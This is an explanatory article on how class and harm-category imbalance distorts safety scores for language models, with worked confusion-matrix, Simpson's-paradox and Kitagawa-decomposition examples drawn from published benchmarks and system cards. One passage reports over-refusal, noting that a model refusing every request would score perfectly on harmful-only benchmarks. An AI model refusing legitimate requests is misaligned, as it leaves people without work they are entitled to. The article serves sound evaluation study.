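# Reporting safety results for language models when one class dominates the test data

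## Classes, harm categories and the counts behind a safety score

A dataset has class imbalance when one label is far more common than the others. Medicine and fraud detection have long dealt with it, since most patients are healthy and most payments are legitimate. It also affects most safety tests of large language models, where testers label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe and one class usually far outnumbers the other. Testers also group items into harm categories, such as self-harm, harassment or copyright violation, and these groups differ in size too. A reader needs to know what the testers counted and how many items were in each group before trusting a percentage computed from such a dataset.

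### A model as classifier, and a model under test

Published safety scores come in two forms that look alike. In one, a language model works as a classifier, which reads a text and assigns it a label. A guard model labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, often so that a company can block the unsafe ones. A judge, which may be a model or a person, labels the responses of the model being tested so that a tester can compute how often that model broke the rules. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, points out that the same software can do both jobs. Each item in a classifier's test has a trusted label from a gold set and a label from the classifier, and the score measures how well the two agree.

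In the other form, the language model itself is tested, and the score is the share of its responses that were safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this the "safe completion rate". Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* calls it the "harmless response rate", and gives 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 on single requests that violate the company's rules. The corresponding violation rates are 1.24% and 2.73%. Anthropic describes the improvement as slight, which is fair for the share of safe responses, but the newer model's violation rate is less than half the older model's.

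Developers sometimes publish both forms in one document. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the recall of the classifiers that screen for harmful hacking requests (the share of harmful examples they flagged). A later chapter covers how often the model itself responded harmlessly without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. These results measure different things, so a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the other.

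A model's safety score still depends on a classifier, because each response has to be judged safe or unsafe. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, treats this step as binary classification. Given an unsafe instruction and a response, the judge decides whether the response fulfils the instruction or refuses it, so the judge's errors affect the score. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same responses from six models were judged under 12 versions of the judge's instructions that differed only in wording. On copyright items, the share of responses judged harmful differed by 39.6 percentage points between the most and least severe wordings. The safest and least safe models kept their places under nearly every wording, but several models in the middle changed order.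 Two models with a large gap between their scores would therefore probably keep their order under a different judge, but two with a small gap might not.

### Imbalance between safe and unsafe

Unsafe material is rare in real traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and about 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures count sensitive messages, and the model would have responded badly to a fraction of them. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of shared conversations from five chatbot platforms, between 6.8% and 9.7% of conversations contained toxic content from the user, depending on the detection tool. The safe class dominates in both sources, but their figures are hard to compare because one counts messages and the other whole conversations,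 "toxic" covers far more than suicidal intent, and conversations that people share may not be typical.

Data for training guard models can be just as lopsided. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.6% of 34,946 prompt-response pairs were harmful, and ordinary training worked poorly as a result. The researchers compared six ways to handle the imbalance, including duplicating harmful pairs until they made up 20% of the data.

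Many other benchmarks contain only harmful prompts. HarmBench, for example, is a widely used set of about 400. This suits their purpose, since harmless prompts can't show whether a model refuses harmful ones, but a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Developers therefore test separately for over-refusal, which means refusing legitimate requests, and a model can do well on one test and worse on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a model that rarely over-refused benign requests on sensitive topics, yet gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

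Most prompts in a test set can be harmful while most of the responses to them are safe. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited HELM Safety, a public suite that scores models on several safety datasets. On three collections of harmful prompts, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, so a judge grading the responses would see roughly 11 to 16 passes for each failure. Prevalence, the share of items that are truly unsafe, is therefore close to 1 for the prompts and below 0.1 for the responses, and readers have to check which of the two a reported prevalence describes.

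### Imbalance between harm categories

Within the unsafe class, some harms have many more test items than others. Stewart and colleagues' audit of HarmBench covered 398 items, divided as follows.

| Harm category | Items | Share of the set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copyright violations | 100 | 25.1% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 16.8% |
| Misinformation | 65 | 16.3% |
| Illegal activities | 63 | 15.8% |
| Chemical or biological harm | 56 | 14.1% |
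| Harassment | 25 | 6.3% |
| General harm | 22 | 5.5% |

HELM Safety averages the item scores into a single HarmBench number. This is a pooled average, which counts every item equally, rather than an equal-weight average, which counts every category equally. Copyright therefore has four times the influence of harassment. Copyright scores also moved the most with the judge's wording in the experiment above. Because copyright makes up a quarter of the set, its swing of 39.6 points alone shifts the total by about ten points.

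A safety dataset can become unbalanced without anyone intending it. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the prompts of ten earlier safety datasets into 44 fine-grained categories. Fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily represented, while self-harm was nearly three times rarer. They describe the earlier datasets as biased towards harms that people perceive as more prevalent. Many categories also had too few prompts for a balanced set once the old prompts were pooled, deduplicated and filtered for quality, so Xie and colleagues wrote new ones until each category had ten. Of the resulting 440 prompts, only 26 were identical to earlier ones. They argue that a failure in a rare category, such as self-harm or the exposure of personal information, can be as severe as one in a better-covered category.

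A test set can be balanced by harm category without being balanced between safe and unsafe classes, and vice versa. SORRY-Bench has exactly ten prompts per category, but all 440 are unsafe. (Its creators call it "class-balanced", but their "classes" are more usefully called harm categories here.) *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset for testing guard models, contains safe and unsafe examples generated in pairs, so the two classes are even. The guard models its creators tested still performed very differently from one harm category to the next.

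### The confusion matrix

Every score for a classifier starts from four counts. Suppose a tester runs a guard model on 1,000 prompts, of which 50 are truly unsafe. The guard flags 40 of those 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe prompts. A confusion matrix counts the prompts by true class and by the guard's decision, with "unsafe" as the positive class.

| | Flagged as unsafe | Not flagged | Total |
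|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Truly unsafe** | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| **Truly safe** | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The table needs a rule for what counts as a flag, because guard models do not always output a yes or no. Some of those covered by SalamahBench have a third label, "controversial", which the tester must count as either flagged or not flagged. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), counts a message as flagged only when the service recommends some action on it, such as human review or blocking. Messages that the service only records count as not flagged. A looser rule would move cases into the flagged column in both rows, raising both catches and false alarms.

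The standard measures are all fractions of these counts, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly unsafe: 50 / 1,000 = 0.05.
- Recall is the share of truly unsafe items that the guard flags: 40 / 50 = 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of truly safe items that the guard leaves unflagged: 855 / 950 = 0.90.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of truly safe items that the guard flags: 95 / 950 = 0.10, or one minus specificity.
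- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe: 40 / 135 = 0.30.
- Accuracy is the share of all items that the guard labels correctly: (40 + 855) / 1,000 = 0.895.

Recall is defined for any class, and specificity is recall on the safe class. When no class is named, "recall" here means recall on unsafe items. Balanced accuracy and F1, which later scores build on, combine measures from this list.

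A false-alarm rate of 0.10 and a precision of 0.30 describe the same 95 mistakes, which are a tenth of the 950 safe prompts but most of the 135 prompts that a human moderator would have to read. The difference comes from the mix of safe and unsafe prompts in the test set. With 500 of each and the same recall and specificity, the guard would have caught 400 unsafe prompts and raised 50 false alarms, for a precision of 0.89. Recall, specificity and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from one row of the table, so adding more prompts of the other class does not change them. Precision and accuracy use both rows, so they change with the prevalence of unsafe prompts. SITO points out that precision on a balanced set reveals little about how many wrong flags a moderator will see when harm is rare.

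Publications also do not always use metric names in the same way. "False-positive rate" normally means the false-alarm rate, as it does in SITO. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of real failures of language-model applications, has an "FPR" column in its comparison of moderation tools. For LLMGuard, it lists 52 true positives, 35 false positives and an FPR of 40.23%. That is 35 / (52 + 35), the share of flags that were wrong, or one minus precision. The same mistake in the worked example would turn a false-alarm rate of 0.10 into 0.70. Readers can catch this quickly when a publication prints the counts, as *RealHarm* does.

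### The accuracy paradox

A program that ignores the prompt and always answers "safe" would be right about all 950 safe prompts in the same set of 1,000 and wrong about all 50 unsafe ones. Its accuracy would be 950 / 1,000 = 0.95, which is 5.5 percentage points higher than the guard's 0.895, but its recall on unsafe prompts would be zero.

Switching from the always-safe program to the guard turns 40 misses into catches and 95 correct answers into false alarms, a net loss of 55 correct answers in 1,000. A guard is more accurate than the always-safe program only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, which means its precision is above one half. Precision depends on the share of unsafe prompts as well as on how well the guard tells the classes apart. With a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, this guard is less accurate than the always-safe program when fewer than one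 prompt in nine is unsafe, and more accurate when the share is higher.

This result is known as the accuracy paradox, in which a classifier with lower accuracy can be the better predictor. *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful* (Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno, 2014) describes the same mechanism, in which a classifier that assigns every case to the largest class is accurate whenever that class holds most of the data. On the guard-training data, where 3.6% of pairs are harmful, such a classifier would be 96.4% accurate.

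On a test set of only harmful prompts, a program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, accuracy and precision, since no flag can be wrong. Specificity and the false-alarm rate are undefined because the set has no safe prompts. Results tables often list such sets beside mixed ones. The evaluation of *GLiGuard* (2026), a guard model, uses five sets for classifying prompts, including HarmBench, which has only harmful prompts, and WildGuardTest, which has both harmful and benign ones. Of these two, only WildGuardTest can show whether a guard flags too many benign prompts.

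## Why the total can rise while a category gets worse

A pooled total counts every item equally, so when a model changes, a gain in a large category can outweigh a loss in a small one. For the same reason, the same models can rank differently on two test sets with different category proportions.

### The share-weighted identity

Suppose a test set has k groups, which may be harm categories or the safe and unsafe classes. Let w be a group's share of all the items and a the model's accuracy on that group. Total accuracy is then

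A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

because each product equals the group's correct answers divided by the number of items in the whole set. When two versions of a model take the same test, the shares stay fixed, so the change in the total is the share-weighted sum of the group changes:

ΔA = w₁Δa₁ + w₂Δa₂ + … + wₖΔaₖ

Take a set of 900 harassment items and 100 self-harm items.

| | Items | Old version | New version | Change in points | Share × change |
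|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harassment | 900 | 80% (720 correct) | 85% (765 correct) | +5 | +4.5 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 90% (90 correct) | 60% (60 correct) | −30 | −3.0 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 81.0% (810 correct) | 82.5% (825 correct) | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The new version makes 40 mistakes on self-harm instead of 10, but its total still goes up. A reader who sees only the totals can't tell this version from one that improved by 1.5 points in every category.

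For the safe and unsafe classes, the identity becomes accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity. At 5% prevalence, the guard model in the earlier worked example has an accuracy of 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.895. Its recall on unsafe prompts contributes only 0.04 of that.

### The break-even rule

With two groups, the total stays level when one group's gain times its share of the test data equals the other group's loss times its share. If the groups are split 9 to 1, a one-point gain in the large group offsets a nine-point loss in the small one. In the example, the harassment score rose by five points, so the self-harm score could have fallen by 45 points, to 45%, before the total stopped rising.

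As a category's share of the test data shrinks, the same gain elsewhere can offset a larger loss in that category. At 5% prevalence, a one-point gain in specificity offsets a 19-point loss in recall. In HarmBench, where harassment has 25 of the 398 items, a one-point gain on everything else offsets a loss of about 15 points on harassment. A model that went from perfect to entirely wrong on harassment would lose only 6.3 points in total. To calculate this offset, a reader needs the number of items in each category as well as results by category, which OpenAI publishes for GPT-5.5.

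The total can also rise when two groups are the same size and one gets worse, provided the other improves by more. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small open models from 2023 and 2024 to give less biased answers about gender. They tested the models on nine attributes, including age, religion and physical appearance, with BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for social bias. Half the questions on each attribute are ambiguous, so the text doesn't say enough to settle the answer and the correct choice is some form of "unknown". The other half are disambiguated, so the text supplies the missing facts. Total accuracy rose for every model on every attribute, but the results for physical appearance look quite different when ambiguous and disambiguated questions are scored separately.

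| Model | Total | Ambiguous questions | Disambiguated questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B | 68.66% → 75.11% | 88.77% → 77.75% | 47.33% → 72.46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.76% → 65.74% | 57.60% → 43.26% | 67.95% → 88.20% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.47% → 80.65% | 88.07% → 85.66% | 66.88% → 75.63% |

On questions about physical appearance, Llama lost 14.34 points on the ambiguous ones and gained 20.25 on the others, for an overall gain of 2.98 points. It also lost points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation (5.63) and disability (3.98), though the total for each category rose. These losses matter in a bias test because a wrong answer to an ambiguous question means the model picked a person without evidence. The physical-appearance results would fit a model that had become more likely to name someone, which improves accuracy when the text supports an answer but causes errors when it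 doesn't.

Paraschou and colleagues relate their findings to Simpson's paradox, which is a loose use of the term. In the strict form of the paradox, every group moves one way and the total moves the other. This can't happen on a fixed test set, because each group's share of the questions is the same for both models. In their results, one group of questions improved and the other got worse, and in that case the average change can be positive or negative.

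### Totals from test sets with different mixes

Published scores often come from different test sets, so each category's share of the test data differs as well as the accuracies. For example, two developers might test their models on the same two harm categories in different proportions.

| | Harassment | Self-harm | Test mix | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 900 / 100 | 86% |
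| Model B | 92% | 60% | 500 / 500 | 76% |

Model B scores higher than Model A on both harassment and self-harm, yet its total is ten points lower. This is because both models score lower on self-harm items, which make up half of B's test and a tenth of A's.

A total that rises while a category gets worse is an example of Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines this as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule described it around 1900, and it is named after Edward Simpson, who published a paper on it in 1951. In Simpson's example, half the treated patients recovered and so did half the untreated ones, but treatment was associated with a higher recovery rate among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%). Women recovered less often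 and made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones, which lowered the overall rate for treated patients. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Italy similarly had a higher overall fatality rate than China, although China's rate was higher in every age group.

Either of two conditions rules out a reversal. If both test sets have the same mix, a model that scores higher in every group also has the higher total. If one model's worst group score is higher than the other model's best, it has the higher total whatever the mixes. Neither condition holds for A and B, because their test sets have different mixes and A's 90% on harassment is far above B's 60% on self-harm.

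The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites simulations in which full reversals occurred in no more than about 3% of cases. This is only mildly reassuring for comparing safety scores, because the simulations drew their tables at random, whereas benchmark developers choose what to include, and the category mix can differ greatly.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) shows how much the mix of questions can matter in tests of general ability. It sorts the questions in 54 benchmarks by subject and skill. More than half the questions in the English version of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, concern the humanities and social science, while 76.1% of those in its Korean counterpart concern science and technology. A gap between a model's English and Korean scores could therefore come partly from the subjects. In 29.5% of pairs drawn from 15 open models, the model that scored higher on science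 questions scored lower on questions about art and sports, so the subject mix could decide which of the two looks better overall. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), using a measure of how evenly models perform across a benchmark's parts, found that rebalancing a benchmark can also change the total by itself. These findings don't show how often such reversals occur in safety tests, but they make an unexplained gap between two totals hard to interpret.

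### Splitting a difference into performance and mix

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the two influences in 1955. Demographers wanted to know how much of the gap between two places' death rates came from their age distributions and how much from different death rates at the same age. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out Kitagawa's method and relate it to the one that economists use for wage gaps. For two models, the calculation has two parts, each added up over the groups:

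- The mix part is the difference between the two test sets' shares, multiplied by the average of the two models' accuracies.
- The performance part is the difference between the two models' accuracies, multiplied by the average of the two test sets' shares.

For B minus A, the average accuracies are 91% on harassment and 55% on self-harm. The mix part, which reflects B's harder mix, is 91 × (0.5 − 0.9) + 55 × (0.5 − 0.1) = −14.4 points. The average shares are 0.7 and 0.3, so the performance part, which reflects B's higher accuracy in both categories, is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = +4.4 points. Together they give the observed difference of −10 points.

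The method needs only group accuracies and shares, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, so a reader can apply it to published results without seeing individual items. It can also help when two versions of a model nominally took the same test. Before its gender training, Mistral 7B gave no valid answer to 105 of the 1,576 questions on physical appearance, 74 of them disambiguated. The published percentages leave out invalid answers, so the mix of question types shifted slightly between the two runs. Applying Kitagawa's formulas to Paraschou and colleagues' counts gives a mix part of −0.35 points and a performance part of +6.80, which add up to the reported gain of 6.45. The shift in mix had little effect here, but it could matter for a model that refuses or garbles many answers in one category.

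One could also calculate the mix part with one model's accuracies and the performance part with the other test set's shares, rather than taking averages. Economists call this choosing a reference group. The table shows the results for models A and B, and for a second comparison in which the old version from the first example took the 900/100 test and the new version took a 500/500 test. The new version would then score 72.5% against the old version's 81.0%, a difference of −8.5 points.

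| Accuracies used for the mix part | B minus A: mix | B minus A: performance | New minus old: mix | New minus old: performance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First model's (A or old) | −16.0 | +6.0 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Second model's (B or new) | −12.8 | +2.8 | −10.0 | +1.5 |
| Average of both | −14.4 | +4.4 | −3.0 | −5.5 |

For A and B, the choice changes the size of each part but not its sign. B is better in both groups, so its performance part is positive whatever the shares. For the old and new versions, both parts change sign. The old version is better at self-harm than at harassment, so extra self-harm items would have raised its score, but they lower the new version's score. Performance therefore improved under one mix and got worse under the other.

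Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found such reversals in real data. They compared deaths among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of a hospital dataset. With linear regression, at least one part changed sign in 27 subsets, though the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two. With TabPFN, a pretrained transformer, the counts were 76 and 19. They recommend reporting the results for both reference groups and object to averaging them, because an average hides the disagreement when the two have opposite signs. The same objection applies to Kitagawa's formula, as the −5.5 in the table illustrates.

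A tester who knows how people will use the model can often avoid the problem by recalculating both totals for the expected mix of requests. B would score higher than A on both a 900/100 mix (88.8% to 86.0%) and a 500/500 mix (76.0% to 70.0%). The old version would score higher than the new one on the even mix (85.0% to 72.5%) but lower on the 900/100 mix, so the choice between them depends on how common self-harm requests are.

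None of these calculations can correct for differences within a category. If B's developer wrote easier self-harm questions than A's developer did, the performance part would include that difference. Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when they explain why a model does worse on new data. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes methods that break each part down further, variable by variable. When comparing two safety models, it is simpler to give both the same items.

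### A crash classifier with a high total and few fatal crashes

Road-crash records, like most safety data, contain many minor cases and a few very serious ones. *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee* (Saroj, Govindu and colleagues, 2026) uses 624,392 crashes that the state recorded over three years. Nobody had an apparent injury in 78.54% of them, while 2.21% caused serious injury and 0.53% were fatal. The researchers turned each record into a text description of the crash, road, vehicles and people, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to assign one of five severity classes.

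The researchers built three datasets and trained a separate model on each. The random sample had 20,000 crashes in roughly the statewide mix. The county-based sample had 19,912, with a target of 210 per county to give rural areas more weight. The severity-balanced sample had 3,288 crashes from each severity class, including every fatal crash in the state's records. They used 70% of each dataset for training, 15% for choosing the best version of the model and 15% for a final test.

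| Result on the final test | Random | County-based | Severity-balanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crashes in the test | 3,000 | 2,940 | 2,465 |
| Fatal crashes in the test | 10 | 22 | 493 |
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 79.1% | 58.0% |
| Weighted F1 | 81.8% | 80.1% | 57.7% |
| Equal-weight F1 | 46.8% | 46.3% | 57.7% |
| F1, no apparent injury | 92.4% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| F1, serious injury | 36.4% | 46.9% | 46.4% |
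| F1, fatal | 17.4% | 26.7% | 65.9% |

F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, so a low value of either keeps it low. Weighted F1 averages the class scores, weighting each class by its share of the test items, so it is the same kind of total as accuracy. These weights reproduce the class imbalance, although the word "weighted" may suggest that they correct for it.

In the random test, the no-injury class has 2,363 of the 3,000 crashes and supplies 72.8 of the 81.8 points of weighted F1. Fatal crashes have a weight of 10 / 3,000, or one third of 1%, and supply less than 0.06 points. If the F1 for fatal crashes rose from 17.4% to 100% and the other class scores stayed the same, weighted F1 would rise only to about 82.1%. A reader could not tell from weighted F1 whether a model finds every fatal crash or almost none. Equal-weight F1, which gives each class a fifth of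 the total, is 35 points lower, so a reader can at least see that there is a problem.

The fatal scores are uncertain. A model would get an F1 of 17.4% if it found two of the ten fatal crashes and labelled 13 crashes as fatal in total. If it found three with the same number of fatal labels, its F1 would be 26.1%, almost the same as the county-based model's. Saroj and colleagues call the estimates from 10 and 22 cases unstable. The model trained and tested on the full random sample had a fatal F1 of 98.5%, but that figure measures only how closely it fitted crashes it had already seen in training.

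In the last row of the table, fatal F1 rises from 17.4% to 65.9% with balanced training, but each model was tested on a different set, so the difference combines the effect of the training data with the effect of the test mix. Saroj and colleagues therefore warn against ranking the three designs by these scores. They describe the results as profiles of three separate experiments, and propose testing all the models on one untouched set with the natural mix and, where useful, on a second, balanced set.

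A rough calculation suggests that the test mix could greatly affect the balanced model's F1 on fatal crashes, even with no change in the model. Suppose its precision and recall on fatal crashes were both 65.9%. It would then have wrongly labelled about 168 of the 1,972 non-fatal crashes in its test as fatal, or 8.5%. At the same rates, it would produce about 255 false fatal labels and seven correct ones on the random test, for an F1 of roughly 5%. The true F1 could still be far below 65.9%, but it would probably be higher than 5%, because serious-injury crashes are more likely than crashes without injuries to be mistaken for fatal ones, and they are much rarer in the random test.

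Kitagawa's split does not apply cleanly to F1. It relies on group scores that stay the same when only the class shares change, as each class's recall does. F1 includes precision, which changes with the shares, so some of the effect of changing shares would be counted as a change in performance.

### When the total is the right number

A total is the right basis for a decision when the test has the same mix of requests as the intended use and every error is equally serious. In the first example, if one in ten real requests concerns self-harm and a self-harm mistake is no worse than a harassment mistake, the new version is the better choice because it makes 175 mistakes per 1,000 requests instead of 190.

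The new version makes 45 fewer mistakes on harassment requests and 30 more on self-harm requests, so it is worse overall if a self-harm mistake is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a harassment mistake. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, it is worse once self-harm makes up more than one seventh of requests. Many people would consider a self-harm mistake well over 1.5 times as harmful, and would keep the old version despite its lower total score.

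Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state the cost condition formally. They give each false alarm a cost of c and each miss a cost of 1 − c, and define regret as the average cost per item compared with a perfect classifier:

regret = c × (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate + (1 − c) × prevalence × miss rate

When c is one half, every error costs one half, and accuracy equals 1 − 2 × regret, so the most accurate classifier also has the lowest cost. One paper argues that accuracy is meaningful only if costs are balanced, prevalence is stable and people agree on the trade-off, and that these conditions rarely hold. In criminal sentencing, for instance, accuracy treats a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad. Accuracy was still the most common measure for such classifiers at two of the three 2024 conferences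 the paper surveyed.

The formula also applies to the accuracy paradox. The guard model in the earlier example catches 40 unsafe prompts that the always-safe program misses, but it raises 95 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

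## Checking what the dataset rewards before scoring a model

A model can score well on a lopsided test without distinguishing safe text from unsafe text. It may give the most common answer every time, or it may recognise which collection an item came from. A tester can estimate what either shortcut would score before running a model, using only the items, their labels and their sources. It makes sense to count the items, define what counts as one decision, and score a few programs that barely read the text before testing whether the model itself relies on the larger class.

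### Tabulate class, harm category and source

The basic tool is a table of item counts with a row for each source (the dataset, website or author that supplied the items) and a column for each class. The unsafe column is split by harm category where labels allow. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations, gives such counts for 13 datasets, nine of which contain only one class.

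| Source | Benign | Malicious |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five malicious-only datasets | 0 | 5,954 |
| Four benign-only datasets | 7,001 | 0 |
| deepset | 343 | 203 |
| jayavibhav | 996 | 1,004 |
| qualifire | 1,205 | 795 |
| safeguard | 1,380 | 620 |
| **Total** | 10,925 | 8,576 |

Two thirds of the prompts come from datasets that each contain only one class, even though the combined data is 56% benign and 44% malicious. A program that used only the dataset's name to predict its most common label would be right on 16,887 of the 19,501 prompts, or 86.6%. *Prompted to Discriminate* guards against this by training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out.

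A real classifier can often infer which dataset a prompt came from by its formatting and vocabulary, even without seeing the dataset's name. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested this on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A classifier trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin then trained malicious-prompt detectors on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and measured their AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn.

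Class imbalance can't explain the fall in AUC, because AUC does not depend on the class shares, and 47% of the prompts were malicious anyway. Balancing the classes in training did not close the gap either. Single-class datasets explain only part of the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable number of both classes.

The table deserves the closest look when all the safe items come from one source. The data for *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a fast prompt filter, has nearly equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts (15,568 and 15,000), but every benign prompt, in both training and test, comes from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. A classifier that learned to recognise AlpacaEval prompts and flagged everything else would get a perfect score. The harmful test prompts come from different collections than the harmful training prompts, but this classifier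 would still flag them because they aren't from AlpacaEval. The safe items in a benchmark of 14 guard models also come from a single source. The remedy is to add safe items from several sources, including those that supplied the unsafe ones.

*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) shows this kind of failure in detectors of malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions that AI agents load. A simple word-based classifier had an equal-weight F1 of 0.932 on a random split but 0.665 on sources absent from its training. On those new sources, it missed only 37 of 839 malicious skills but wrongly flagged 340 of 545 benign ones. One source accounted for 293 of these false alarms, which a tester would notice only by tabulating errors by source.

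It also helps to record how the items were chosen. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) built a guard model for Taiwanese prompts, using data from chatbot conversations and a discussion board. Of the 669 unsafe prompts that their annotators found, 621 came from the board. To balance the two sources, they had a language model turn safe chatbot prompts into unsafe ones, and kept 633 that passed human review. Automated tools had already scored their safe prompts as low in toxicity, so a low false-alarm rate on them is little evidence of how the model treats harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

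Counts by harm category can also reveal problems. *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro, 2025) lists 8,331 items on suicide and self-harm but only 30 on criminal planning. Its category counts also add up to about 930 fewer than the 15,869 unsafe items, so some items have no listed category. A tester who finds a gap like this should locate the missing items before calculating any average by category.

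### Fix the unit of counting

Many safety datasets label each item for several harms, so the class shares depend on what counts as one decision. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses 1,250 prompts, each with a response from GPT-4 or GPT-5.1. Annotators rated every prompt and every response for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on a four-point scale from safe to high severity. The researchers tested language models as graders and scored each category separately, which turned 1,250 records into 5,000 decisions.

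| Unit | Harmful prompts | Score for always "no harm" | Harmful responses | Score for always "no harm" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Category decision (5,000) | 854 (17.1%) | 82.9% | 146 (2.9%) | 97.1% |
| Whole record (1,250) | 854 (68.3%) | 31.7% | 141 (11.3%) | 88.7% |

On the response decisions, the constant answer scored 97.1%. Both graders did worse with basic instructions, with DeepSeek V3.1 scoring 96.2% and GPT-5 scoring 93.4%. On prompts, where harm is more common, the constant answer scored 82.9% and both graders did better, with DeepSeek scoring 88.7% and GPT-5 scoring 91.8%.

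For prompts, the larger class depends on whether you count prompts or category decisions. Most prompts are harmful, but most decisions are safe, because each harmful prompt is harmful in exactly one of the four categories and so adds one harmful decision and three safe ones. Neither share describes real traffic, because annotators wrote the prompts to cover the categories and severity levels.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) uses a much stricter unit of scoring. The two open-weight models label content according to a policy the user supplies. In OpenAI's internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model's labels matched the gold set under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, against 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking.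 On two other datasets, the safeguard models had F1 scores between 79% and 83%.

The larger model could score 46.3% and still get most policy decisions right. If errors under different policies were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right on 46.3% of items. With four policies, it would need only 82.5% on each to get the same score. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so readers can't convert the score into an accuracy per policy. It also does not give the share of items that violate no policy, which is the score a program would get by always answering "no violation".

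The same rule would change the results for Hu and colleagues' graders. GPT-5 made 329 errors across the 5,000 response decisions. It got all four categories right for between 73.7% and 93.4% of responses, depending on how many errors fell on the same response. The constant answer would get all four right for 88.7%.

The best unit to score is the one the system acts on. If a system blocks a whole response when it finds any harm, the response is the natural unit. If it sends each kind of harm to a different team, category decisions are more useful. A score can only be meaningfully compared with baselines that use the same unit.

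### Score trivial baselines

A baseline is the score of a simple program on the same test. Three baselines use only the prevalence p of unsafe items, not the items' text. Random guessing here means answering "unsafe" with probability p for every item.

| Program | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always safe | 1 − p | 0 | 1 |
| Always unsafe | p | 1 | 0 |
| Random guessing at the class shares | p² + (1 − p)² | p | 1 − p |

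At 5% prevalence, random guessing has an accuracy of 90.5%, compared with 89.5% for the guard model in the earlier worked example. On Hu and colleagues' response decisions, random guessing would score 94.3%, which is higher than GPT-5's accuracy. Like the always-safe program, random guessing is not the better choice despite its higher accuracy, because it would catch only 5% of the unsafe prompts and 2.9% of the harmful response labels.

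A keyword filter is a slightly stronger baseline. It flags any text that contains a word from a fixed list, such as "bomb" or "overdose". The tester should write the list before looking at the test labels, or build it from separate training data. If the filter comes close to a guard model's score, vocabulary alone nearly separates the classes, and the test can't show that the guard does more than match words. The word-based classifier in *MaliciousSkillBench* is a trained version of this filter, and its score of 0.932 on a random split suggests that the split is easy.

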